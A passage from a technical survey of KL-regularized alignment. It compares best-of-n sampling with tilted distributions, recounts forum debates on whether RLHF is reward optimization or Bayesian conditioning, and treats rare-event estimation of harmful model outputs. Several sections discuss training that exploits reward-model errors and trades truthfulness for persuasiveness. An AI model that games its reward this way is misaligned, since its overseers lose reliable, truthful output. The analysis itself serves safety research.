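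The conditioning view suggests why. The best of $n$ draws has roughly the reward that a single draw reaches with probability $1/n$, so keeping it is much like conditioning on an event of probability about $1/n$. If the output has $m$ tokens and its reward is a sum over tokens, the event is that the average reward per token is high, and the Gibbs principle applies with the tokens as the samples.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, turned this into a theorem. They assume that the reference model draws its $m$ tokens independently from one fixed distribution, and that the reward is a bounded sum of token rewards. They set $n = \exp(m\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the KL budget per token, and compare best-of-$n$ with the tilted distribution that spends the same budget. As $m$ grows,

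$$\frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n} \,\|\, \pi^*\right) \to 0.$$

The proof first uses large-deviation estimates to show that the two methods reach the same reward per token. It then bounds the KL divergence between them. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the reference model is at most $\log n = m\delta$. If its expected reward is also within $\epsilon$ of the optimum for that budget, the closed form of the objective implies that its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most $\epsilon/\beta$.

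Exact equality fails even in tiny cases. In one of their examples, a model writes two independent tokens and the sampler keeps the better of two draws. Each token of the winner is 0 with probability 0.334. If the winner's tokens were independent, both would be 0 with probability 0.112, but the actual probability is 0.078. The tilted distribution keeps the tokens independent here, so it differs from best-of-2. The gap can still be small in practice. With randomly chosen token distributions and rewards over vocabularies of more than a thousand tokens, Yang and colleagues found a KL divergence between the methods of at most 0.01 nats for every $n$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten tokens in the vocabulary, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

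In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar removed the assumption that tokens are independent. Their reference model is a Markov chain that can eventually get from any state to any other, has no fixed cycle, and starts from its long-run distribution. The reward is a sum over pairs of adjacent states. They prove the same limit for $n = \exp(m\delta)$. Because a state can hold a window of recent tokens, these assumptions allow a penalty for repetition, but not a reward for the correctness of a whole answer.

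The factor $1/m$ in both theorems matters a good deal. The introduction to Yang and colleagues' paper describes the divergence itself as vanishingly small, but the theorem bounds only the divergence per token, and the total can grow. Let each token be B with probability 0.1, let the reward be the number of Bs, and take $\delta = 0.511$. The tilted model then writes each B with probability 0.5, and $n = (5/3)^m$. The distributions are simple enough to compute:

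| Tokens | Draws | Bs in best-of-$n$ (mean ± s.d.) | Bs in tilted model (mean ± s.d.) | Total KL (nats) | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27,351 | 9.0 ± 0.7 | 10 ± 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.044 |
| 100 | $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ | 48.6 ± 0.7 | 50 ± 5.0 | 1.61 | 0.016 |

The number of Bs in the tilted model spreads out as the text gets longer, while the number in the best of many draws always falls in the same narrow band. So the total divergence grows roughly as half the logarithm of $m$, even though the divergence per token shrinks. A few tokens from the middle of the text would look almost the same under either method, but the complete texts would be easy to tell apart.

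The difference is largest for unusual outputs. At 100 tokens, the tilted model writes 60 or more Bs about 2.8% of the time, while best-of-$n$ does so about three times in a trillion. This example contradicts Yang and colleagues' conjecture that the probabilities of atypical rewards would fall at the same exponential rate under both methods. Closeness per token therefore doesn't make the two methods interchangeable when an aligned model's rare failures matter.

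The number of draws required is another obstacle. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens takes about 22,000 draws and a text of 1,000 tokens takes about $10^{43}$. A practical limit of $n = 64$ draws restricts the budget for the whole output to at most 4.2 nats, however long it is.

At a fixed $n$, the match depends on how rewards are distributed under the reference model. Best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking of the outputs, but the tilt depends on the size of the differences between rewards. For rewards that never tie, Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the two distributions coincide for a given $n \ge 2$ exactly when

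$$\Pr_{\pi_0}(r \le l) = \exp\left(\frac{l - b}{\beta (n-1)}\right) \quad \text{for } l \le b,$$

where $b$ is the highest possible reward. A developer would have to be lucky to have such a reward.

Pass-or-fail rewards, such as a check of a mathematical answer, give many responses the same score. If the sampler breaks these ties at random, best-of-$n$ exactly matches a tilted distribution at every $n$, because both change only the total probability of passing and keep the relative probabilities within the passing and failing groups. In the three-token example, best-of-59 passes with probability $1 - 0.972^{59} \approx 0.81$ and is exactly the tilted distribution with $\beta \approx 0.199$. The acceptance procedure at $\beta = 0.2$ reaches almost the same distribution in 29 draws on average, though an unlucky run can take many more.

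## The view that it is reward optimization

Proponents of this view accept that KL-regularized training is mathematically identical to conditioning, but they think developers can learn little from this about the models they get. Real training only approximates the tilted distribution, and many recent training runs leave out the KL penalty that the identity depends on. It is also not obvious that a developer who wants good answers should want a posterior. Proponents see alignment as ordinary reward optimization and the penalty as one of several tools for controlling it.

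### Does a developer want a posterior?

Korbak presented *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and readers there raised several of these objections. Paul Christiano, one of the developers of training on human feedback, liked separating modelling from inference but doubted that collapse is bad in itself. Christiano argued that the best action is not random, so a model should usually give whichever output looks best given its beliefs.

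Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another a 40% chance. Always giving the first answer is right 60% of the time, while picking answers in proportion to those chances is right only 52% of the time. Randomness helps if the model has two attempts and no memory of the first, because two random picks include the right answer 76% of the time. But a model that remembers a failed first attempt is certain to succeed by trying the other answer. Christiano therefore proposes fixing repetitive outputs by rewarding the model for solving the problem given that its earlier attempts failed. He called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack", useful mainly because it keeps the model exploring and gives the reward model, the network that predicts human ratings, time to keep up.

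Another participant disagreed for two reasons. One, shared with Hubinger and colleagues, was that the trained model should remain a conditioned predictor. The other was that human feedback on hard questions may never be fully reliable, and staying near the existing data guards against exploiting mistakes in that feedback.

Korbak replied to Christiano that web text may already be roughly aligned with human preferences. If so, the reward model only has to correct that text, not define good behaviour from scratch, and it only has to work on similar text. This is a good argument for some penalty when the reward is imperfect, and it is close to Christiano's point about the reward model keeping up with the policy. It gives much less reason to want the exact posterior at a particular $\beta$.

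Jacob Hilton objected on practical grounds. He expected that when training changes the model only a little, any method would work if it raised the reward reasonably well and controlled the amount of change. A developer who tunes PPO properly can remove the KL penalty, because PPO already limits how far each update moves the model. Korbak replied that such limits and early stopping are both implicit KL penalties, so one can still see the training as updating a prior.

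A short calculation supports Korbak up to a point. Suppose each update exactly solves its own KL-regularized problem, with the previous model as the reference and a coefficient $\eta$. Each update then multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\eta}$ and renormalizes, so after $k$ updates

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{k r(y)/\eta}.$$

This is the tilted distribution with $\beta = \eta/k$. A hundred updates with $\eta = 10$ give the same model as one exact update with $\beta = 0.1$. This $\beta$ falls with each update, so its final value depends on when training stops rather than on a deliberate choice. Real updates adjust shared network weights using a limited sample of outputs, so the model can leave the family of tilted distributions at the first step.

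One commenter asked about models that query a search engine or talk to a person during training, where the model controls only part of what happens. Korbak called the remaining disagreement mostly philosophical. Someone who wants a decision-maker may value closeness to the original distribution only as a means, while someone who wants a conversational source of knowledge might value closeness to human knowledge and reasoning for its own sake.

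### Selecting outputs or changing the model

A second forum debate followed *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (Buck, 2022), a post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The commenter davidad argued that filtering finished outputs is safer than reinforcement learning. Human raters prefer an impressive-looking made-up answer to "I don't know", so their approval is only a proxy for quality. Ordinary text that looks well reasoned also tends to be coherent and consistent with other information. According to davidad, filtering preserves this correlation, while reinforcement learning puts pressure on the model to break it.

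Erik Jenner gave an example in the comments. Each output has a proxy score $X$ and a true quality $Y$, which are jointly Gaussian and positively correlated. If one drew 1,000 outputs and kept the one with the highest $X$, it would probably also have a high $Y$. Alternatively, one could change the parameters of the distribution until a typical output had an equally high $X$. If that change only moved the mean of $X$, quality would not improve.

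The KL penalty discriminates between these possibilities. Let both variables have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model, with correlation 0.5, and use $X$ as the reward. The tilted distribution is then

$$\pi^*(x, y) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{x/\beta}}{Z}\, \pi_0(y \mid x).$$

Like filtering, tilting changes how often each proxy score occurs but not the distribution of quality at a given score.

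| Method | Mean proxy score | Mean quality | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 1,000 by proxy score | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.91 |
| Tilted distribution, $\beta \approx 0.31$ | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.25 |
| Moving only the mean of $X$ | 3.24 | 0 | 7.00 |

Moving only the mean of $X$ has the highest KL divergence because it produces many outputs that combine a high proxy score with ordinary quality, and such outputs are rare under the reference model. An optimizer that solved the KL-regularized problem exactly would never choose it. Buck replied to davidad with a more general version of this point, that the exact solution just gives more weight to answers the overseer likes, so there is no particular reason to expect it to be worse than best-of-$n$. Jenner also became less sure of the argument after considering this result.

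Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, then worked out a case in which training does go wrong. A model blends three modules. The first promotes text that is both true and persuasive, the second promotes only truth, and the third promotes only persuasiveness. Each module has a weight of one third and produces scores with standard deviation 1, averaging 1 for the first two modules and 2 for the third. The model's persuasiveness then averages 1 and its truthfulness 0.67. Among outputs with a persuasiveness of 2, truthfulness averages 1.17. But if training can only adjust the weights and the reward is persuasiveness, it gives all the weight to the third module, which raises average persuasiveness to 2 and lowers average truthfulness to 0.

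Christiano pointed out that this model cannot represent the tilted distribution. With a KL penalty, such a mismatch can arise only from a limit on what the model can represent. Marks agreed about the example but doubted that a real network would approximate the tilted distribution well after fine-tuning. Whether it would is an empirical question. Marks was also sceptical that the example explains the failures people see in practice, because models chosen by best-of-$n$ exploit reward errors too.

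Exact tilting can still do worse than filtering when the reward has a large error. The commenter LawrenceC imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, plus one adversarial sentence with a mistaken reward of 100,000. If all are equally likely under the reference model, requiring a reward above 99 selects the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 draws. The tilted distribution gives it about half the total probability at $\beta = 7{,}200$, where the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst. Any $\beta$ small enough to noticeably favor the better ordinary sentences makes the model write the adversarial one almost every time.

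### The penalty in current training

Early work on training language models from human feedback adjusted the penalty coefficient $\beta$ automatically. *Lecture 10*, Lambert's 2026 lecture on training methods, describes how developers chose a target KL divergence and used a controller to raise $\beta$ when the model had moved too far from the reference and lower it when the model had moved too little. Each adjustment was at most 2%. Later developers mostly settled on a small fixed $\beta$. Many who train reasoning models on checkable answers then removed the penalty. Lambert's explanation is that a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less need to stay close to the reference.

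Developers have also dropped the KL penalty when training models to use tools over many steps. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set $\beta = 0$.

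These developers still limit how far the model moves, but they measure the distance from the model that generated its training data. The two models can differ because an agent's attempt at a task can take more than 20 turns, and the network may change before the attempt is finished. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the network. The TMax team found instabilities that increased past ten turns and were absent below five. A method called DPPO estimates the divergence between the two models at each token and ignores the token's contribution to training when the divergence is too large. GLM-5 and the Kimi models use similar filters, but none of these filters pulls the model back towards $\pi_0$.

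With $\beta = 0$ and a pass-or-fail reward, many models are optimal, and the conditioned model is just the one nearest to the reference. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards solutions near the original model, even without a KL penalty. This gives the conditioning view some support outside its formal assumptions, but staying near the original model is a much weaker result than converging to the nearest solution.

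### When the code optimizes something else

A developer who keeps the penalty may still not be optimizing the intended objective. Training programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled texts, and an estimator can have the right average value but the wrong average gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network. This happens because changing the network alters both the log-ratio of each text and how often the model writes that text, but a program that treats the samples as fixed accounts only for the change in the log-ratio.

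Let the log-ratio be denoted by $\ell(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$. The true gradient of the KL divergence is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell\, \nabla \log \pi]$. If a program averages $\ell$ over fixed samples and differentiates the result, it gets $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla \log \pi]$ on average, which is zero for every model. The program still reports the KL divergence correctly, but the penalty has no average effect on training.

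Another common estimator is $e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$. It has the same average as $\ell$ when the two models can produce the same outputs, it is never negative, and it usually varies less. Differentiating it with the samples fixed gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[(1 - e^{-\ell})\, \nabla \log \pi\right] = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\nabla \log \pi\right] = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi),$$

which is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, note, citing Tang and Munos, that GRPO, a popular method for training reasoning models, may have estimated this divergence by accident. They also derive the optimum for a penalty in this direction:

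$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_0(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. This is not a tilted distribution. In the three-token example, where an output passes if it has at least two Bs, the two optima happen to be almost the same at $\beta = 0.2$, with pass rates of 81%. At $\beta = 0.1$, outputs from the accidental optimum fail 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.16% for the tilted distribution.

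Such errors are common. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), an empirical analysis, found that several widely used estimators can produce biased gradients. Liu and colleagues identified another bias, which arises when programs train on samples from an older model without using importance weights to correct for the difference.

Developers also clip the log-ratio, replacing any value above a threshold $\tau$ with $\tau$ and any value below $-\tau$ with $-\tau$, so that a few extreme samples do not destabilize training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves bounds in which a lower threshold reduces the sampling noise but adds an error that more data cannot remove. The clipped penalty cannot exceed $\beta\tau$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 5$, a model that always writes the same text incurs a penalty of at most 0.5, however unlikely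 that text was under the reference model, while the unclipped penalty for a long text could be a hundred times larger.

### Collapse at the exact optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would stand even if training were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley credited the KL penalty with preventing distribution collapse, and there is a simple proof that it does so in one sense. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states it, if the reference model gives every output some probability, then so does the optimum. But a probability can be positive and still far too small to matter. The ratio between two outputs under the tilted distribution shows how small:

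$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If two correct solutions to a mathematical problem both have reward 1 and the reference model prefers the first by 9 to 1, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1 at every $\beta$. Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't make the second solution more common relative to the first. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they want every high-reward output to have a high probability. "Collapse" is a strong word for odds of 9 to 1, since ten correct samples would include the rarer solution about 65% of the time. At a million to one, both the trained model and the reference model would in practice always write the same solution.

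A slight difference in reward changes the result greatly. At $\beta = 0.01$, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the second solution has the higher reward, the original odds of 9 to 1 against it become about 2,400 to 1 in its favour. The two solutions are equally likely only if the gap is $0.01 \times \log 9 \approx 0.022$, and a learned reward model could easily give two equally good answers scores that differ by more than this. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the same gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, more than $10^{43}$. The objection succeeds in this case, because the exact optimum produces one of two nearly equal answers essentially every time.

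Other researchers attribute mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence, because fitting a simple distribution by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ tends to cover one peak of the target and miss the others. GX-Chen and colleagues respond that this happens when the fitted distribution is too simple to match the target. A sufficiently flexible model reaches the same target in either direction, so the target's shape matters more than the direction. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to reward maximization itself and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of that outcome, so that rare good outcomes count for more.

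The equal-reward case also helps distinguish a bad target from bad training. Several research groups have found that reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. With a pass-or-fail reward, the tilted distribution cannot produce this pattern, so when the pattern occurs, training has not reached that distribution. If the reference model sometimes solves a problem and sometimes fails, tilting raises the chance of success on each independent attempt, and therefore the chance of at least one success in any number of attempts.

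Defenders of the conditioning view have a direct answer to the unequal-reward case: the developer specified the wrong target, and the optimum is still a posterior. In Korbak, Perez and Buckley's terms, this is an error of modelling and not of inference. GX-Chen and colleagues largely agree, since they describe the loss of diversity as a consequence of solving the stated problem correctly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a recipe for choosing a better target. If $q$ is the distribution the developer wants, set the reward to

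$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Then $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$ equals $q$, so the KL-regularized optimum is exactly the desired distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues do something similar for outputs above a quality threshold. They pick one good output as an anchor and adjust the rewards of the others to cancel the reference model's preferences among them. The rarer of the two solutions at 9 to 1 gets a bonus of $\beta \log 9$, which makes the odds even. The method improved both quality and diversity in their experiments on language models and molecule-design models.

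The answer preserves the conditioning view but makes it less informative. The recipe works for any $q$ that gives positive probability to the same outputs as the reference model, so every such distribution is a posterior for some reward. Calling an aligned model a posterior is informative only if the reward means something apart from the distribution it produces, such as evidence that an answer is correct. The bonus of $\beta \log 9$ is not evidence of that kind, because both solutions are correct and the bonus depends only on how often the reference model wrote each one. Conditioning on correctness alone would leave the odds at 9 to 1. Hubinger and colleagues would have a reason to keep those odds, since they want to preserve what the predictor has learned, but a mathematician looking for a new proof would probably prefer the bonus.

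## The view that it is a rare-event problem

A mathematician who wants a new proof from a language model may have a more basic problem than choosing which posterior to aim for. If the reference model writes a correct proof once in a billion attempts, ordinary sampling will almost never produce one, however well the target is specified. Rarity is also a problem for a developer who fears a particular output. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that training often makes undesirable outputs improbable without eliminating them, and that events too rare to show up in testing will still occur once enough people use the model. At a billion outputs a day, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance per output happens about once a day.

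Statistical physicists and simulation researchers think rare events are the real difficulty. They accept the tilted distribution as the target and the h-transform as the way to reach it, but using either requires $h$ or $Z$. These are averages over the reference model's outputs, and outputs that the model almost never produces can dominate them. So these researchers would judge an alignment method by how accurately it estimates $h$ or $Z$, and by whether its user can tell how large the error is.

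### From molecules to language models

Chemists ran into the problem in molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms in tiny time steps. A protein can stay near one shape for billions of steps before it changes to another. An extra force makes the change happen sooner, and results by Jarzynski and others show how to correct the statistics for the force afterwards. In practice the correction often works badly because it requires sampling over whole trajectories. *Efficient Rare Event Simulation by Optimal Nonequilibrium Forcing* (Hartmann and Schütte, 2012) replaces that sampling problem with a search for the best force, which is an optimal control in the sense used earlier.

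Chetrite and Touchette studied processes conditioned on an unusual long-run average, such as a particle current far above its normal value. Over long times, such a process behaves like an unconditioned Markov process with different transition probabilities, given by a generalized h-transform. In *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes* (2015), they showed that the same process also minimizes an objective built from relative entropy. In *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (2020), Rose, Mair and Garrahan used reinforcement learning to find a dynamics under which the rare trajectories become common. *Reinforcement learning of rare diffusive dynamics* (2021) extends the approach to diffusions, where the algorithm adjusts a force and trains a value function to estimate how relevant each state is to the rare event.

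Rose, Mair and Garrahan are also among Dorman's co-authors on a 2026 paper that makes the link to alignment explicit. It states that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same objective as rare-event sampling, since both combine a reward summed over a trajectory with a KL penalty. Physicists write the tilt as $e^{-\lambda\phi}$, where $\phi$ is the quantity of interest, so their $-\lambda\phi$ corresponds to $r/\beta$ here. The paper also estimates the probabilities of rare outputs from a small story-writing model.

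The shared objective has a practical consequence. If a trained model $\pi$ is exactly the tilted distribution, then every output $y$ that it writes satisfies

$$\frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \log Z.$$

A developer can compute the left side for a single output, so one sample from a perfectly aligned model is enough to find the partition function $Z$. If $\pi$ is imperfect, the left side varies between outputs, but the average of its exponential over the model's outputs is still $Z$, provided that $\pi$ gives nonzero probability to every output the target can produce. An aligned model can therefore serve as a proposal distribution for estimating $Z$, and the quality of that estimate provides a test of the model that its average reward does not.

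### Learning a committor by steering

Du and colleagues built REACT, a method that learns the committor $h(x)$, which is the chemists' term for the h-function for completing a reaction. Earlier training methods all need samples from the region between the reactant and product states, which ordinary simulation seldom visits. REACT starts with a rough estimate of $h$, steers the simulation by adding the control $\sigma^\top \nabla \log h$, and uses the resulting trajectories to improve the estimate.

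A complication is that $h$ is zero at the reactant state, so its logarithm is infinite there. Du and colleagues therefore learn

$$h_\xi(x) = \xi + (1 - 2\xi)\,h(x)$$

for a small $\xi$, which keeps the function between $\xi$ and $1-\xi$. This replaces conditioning with tilting. It gives weight $1-\xi$ to trajectories that reach the product and $\xi$ to those that return to the reactant, just as a reward of 1 for reaching the product would if $e^{1/\beta} = (1-\xi)/\xi$. For $\xi = 0.01$ that means $\beta \approx 0.22$. The user recovers $h$ afterwards by inverting the formula.

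Trajectories can also take a very long time to reach either state. REACT cuts them off at a fixed time and uses the current estimate at the stopping point in place of the final outcome. Du and colleagues prove that, under conditions on smoothness and growth, the true function is the only one consistent with this procedure, so a wrong estimate cannot reproduce itself. They also prove that one of their two training losses, Value Matching, is stationary only at the true function. This result applies to optimization over functions, and a finite neural network may do worse. Their other loss has no such guarantee.

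In experiments, REACT gave more accurate committors, reaction rates and transition paths than existing methods. The molecular systems ranged from alanine dipeptide, a standard small test molecule, to a mini-protein folding in water, a system with thousands of atoms. These results are good evidence that estimating $h$ and steering with it can improve each other.

It is weaker evidence about text because a chemist can start simulations anywhere, including halfway through a reaction, while a developer usually doesn't know which half-written texts are halfway to the event. Text also requires accurate estimates where $h$ is tiny. When a single barrier separates the two states, the reaction rate depends mostly on shapes near the barrier, where $h$ is not close to 0 or 1. But the probability of a rare output is the value of $h$ at the start, which is tiny. If $h = 10^{-6}$ and $\xi = 0.01$, then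 $h_\xi = 0.01000098$, and a 1% error in $h_\xi$ is a hundred times larger than $h$.

### Why the ideal sampler needs the answer

Plain sampling is the obvious alternative, but by the earlier formula, it takes $10^8$ draws to estimate a probability of $p = 10^{-6}$ with a relative error of 10%. The event would occur about a hundred times in those draws. If each output is a thousand tokens long, the draws total a hundred billion tokens for one event and one prompt. A developer who stops after a million draws has a 37% chance of seeing no events and estimating the probability as zero. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove that as events get rarer, plain sampling converges only if the expected number of events in $n$ draws, $np$, grows without bound.

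Sampling from the exactly conditioned process would remove the error altogether, as it did in the three-token example. Following the importance weight one token at a time shows why. Each token contributes the inverse of its h-transform ratio, so for an output that ends in the event,

$$\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y \mid E)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{h(y_{<t})}{h(y_{\le t})} = \frac{h(\text{empty prefix})}{1} = p.$$

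The intermediate values of $h$ cancel, so every output has the same weight and the estimator has zero variance. That weight is $h$ at the empty prefix, which is the unknown probability itself, so building the sampler requires already knowing the quantity it is meant to estimate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show that the obvious ways to find $h$ don't work for language models. One is to compute $h$ backwards from the finished outputs, since its value at any prefix is the average of its values one token later. This is impractical because even GPT-2, an early and small language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about $10^{47}$ continuations of just ten tokens. Another is to train a network to predict $h$ from ordinary outputs, but only one output in $1/p$ would be a positive example.

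Physicists sometimes sample rare events by working backwards in time. *Sampling rare trajectories using stochastic bridges* (Aguilar, Baron and colleagues, 2021) simulates a random walk that starts at 25 and tends to drift downwards. None of the ordinary runs passed 70 within 500 steps. The paper then chooses an endpoint, runs the process in reverse from there, and weights each path by the probability of its endpoint. The step that takes the most computation is finding how likely the original process is to be in each state at each time. For a language model, this approach does not help if the state is the whole text, because the difficulty is finding the texts. Once a text is finished, it has only one possible history, and its probability is easy to compute.

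A rough guess at $h$ can be enough for an estimator, because importance weights give the right average for any proposal that can produce every output in the event. Suppose a model writes 100 independent tokens, each B with probability 0.1, and the event is at least 50 Bs. Its probability is $5.8 \times 10^{-24}$, so plain sampling would take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ draws for a relative error of 10%. A proposal that writes B with probability 0.5 at every position needs about 900 draws for the same error.

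That proposal was easy to find because the event depends only on the number of Bs. It is much harder to tell which tokens to favour for an event such as "the agent deletes important data". For such events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues train a second language model as the proposal.

### The exponential of the KL divergence

How good does a proposal have to be? Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found that the required number of samples is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the target from the proposal. For alignment, the simplest proposal is the reference model itself. Draw $n$ outputs from it and let $\hat Z$ be their average value of $e^{r/\beta}$. Write $D = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0)$. If $n = e^{D+t}$ for some $t \ge 0$, then

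$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat Z}{Z} - 1\right| \le e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr_{\pi^*}\left(\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_0} > D + \frac{t}{2}\right)}.$$

With only $n = e^{D-t}$ draws, the probability that $\hat Z$ is at least half of $Z$ is at most $e^{-t/2}$ plus twice the probability, under the target, that the log-ratio is at most $D - t/2$. When the log-ratio stays close to its average, both results are useful, and about $e^D$ draws are necessary and sufficient.

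At 10 nats this is about 22,000 draws, and at 30 nats about $10^{13}$. For conditioning on an event with probability $p$, $D = \log(1/p)$, so the rule gives $1/p$, which matches the number of plain samples needed. If training has reached the tilted distribution, the KL divergence that developers monitor during training is therefore also the logarithm of the number of reference outputs needed to get the same averages by reweighting.

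Too few samples usually make the estimate of $Z$ too low, and the error may be hard to detect from the samples. In the earlier 100-token model, if the reward is the number of Bs and $e^{1/\beta} = 9$, the tilted model writes B half the time, the KL divergence is 51.1 nats, and $Z$ is about $3 \times 10^{25}$. Most of $Z$ comes from outputs with around 50 Bs, but the best of a million reference outputs will usually have about 27. The estimate from those million outputs is roughly a millionth of the true value, yet the standard error computed from them is only 40% to 90% of the estimate.

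Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the common practice of stopping once the estimated variance falls below a threshold is unreliable. For any threshold there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which a user following this rule will very probably have stopped, but some problems need more samples than that.

The true variance misleads in the opposite direction, because an estimator's relative error, as defined earlier, can overstate the number of samples a developer needs. In the 100-token example, reducing the estimator's standard deviation to 10% of $Z$ would take about $10^{46}$ draws, because outputs with far more than 50 Bs are extremely rare but have enormous weights. The exponential rule gives $10^{22}$ draws. The log-ratio has a standard deviation of 11 nats here, so each standard deviation of safety margin multiplies that count by about 60,000. Even with that margin, the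 estimate will usually be close to $Z$ long before its variance is small.

The exponential rule can also mislead when a small share of the target's probability contributes most of the KL divergence. If a target gives 99% of its probability to ordinary outputs, with log-ratios near zero, and 1% to outputs with a log-ratio of 1,000, the KL divergence is about 10 nats and the rule suggests 22,000 draws. But a handful of draws already gives 99% of $Z$, and no feasible number will find the rest. Beh and colleagues show that the estimate converges if and only if the ratio of target to proposal probability, at an output drawn from the target, becomes negligible compared with the number of draws $n$. The missing 1% hardly affects the estimate of $Z$, but it could contain every output that a safety team is looking for.

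### Imperfect proposals

A better proposal than the reference model lowers the cost, but small errors add up. Hartmann and Richter (2021), in *Nonasymptotic bounds for suboptimal importance sampling*, show that for a proposal $q$ the relative error of a single sample is at least

$$\sqrt{e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, q)} - 1}.$$

The KL divergence between two language models is a sum over tokens. Suppose a learned proposal is nearly right, with an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the divergence adds up to 10 nats, and reducing the relative error to 10% takes at least 2.2 million samples. Over 3,000 tokens, the same accuracy takes at least $10^{15}$ samples.

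Hartmann and Richter also work out a Gaussian example exactly. If the proposal has the right shape but its mean is off by 0.1 standard deviations in each of $d$ dimensions, the relative error of one sample is $\sqrt{e^{0.01 d} - 1}$, which is 1.3 in 100 dimensions and 148 in 1,000. For a diffusion with a constant error in its control, the exponent grows in proportion to the length of the simulation. They also prove an upper bound on the relative error, but users can seldom rely on it as a guarantee because it depends on the largest ratio of target to proposal probability, which is hard to compute and can be infinite.

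The direction of the divergence matters when an aligned model is used as the proposal. KL-regularized training minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, while the number of samples needed for estimation depends on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$. Suppose the target divides its probability equally between two kinds of answer, and the trained model matches the target's relative probabilities within one kind but produces the other only once in a billion outputs. Its objective is only about $0.69\,\beta$ below the maximum, so training may well stop there. A developer who draws a million outputs will almost certainly see only the common kind. The log importance weight, $r/\beta - \log(\pi/\pi_0)$, will then be the same for every output, but the resulting estimate of $Z$ will be half the true value.

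Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, warn that a poorly chosen proposal can do much worse than plain sampling, and that the instability may not show until after a massive amount of data. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest single sample's share of the total weight, but they give a counterexample to their own test that works like the two kinds of answer above. The best argument for the rare-event view is that an aligned model can look finished by its reward, objective and importance weights while it is missing half of the target.

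### Which rewards make tilting feasible

The exponential cost applies to reweighting independent samples. Methods that use the network in another way can sometimes avoid it. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, show that a diffusion model can sample efficiently from the tilt for any linear reward, however large the KL divergence. Let $p_s$ be the distribution of the reference model's outputs after shrinking them by $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ and adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$. A diffusion network estimates the score, $\nabla \log p_s$. For a reward $r(x) = b \cdot x$, set $v = b/\beta$. The score of the tilted distribution is then

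$$\nabla \log p_s^*(x) = \frac{v}{\sqrt{1-s^2}} + \nabla \log p_s\left(x + \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{1-s^2}}\,v\right).$$

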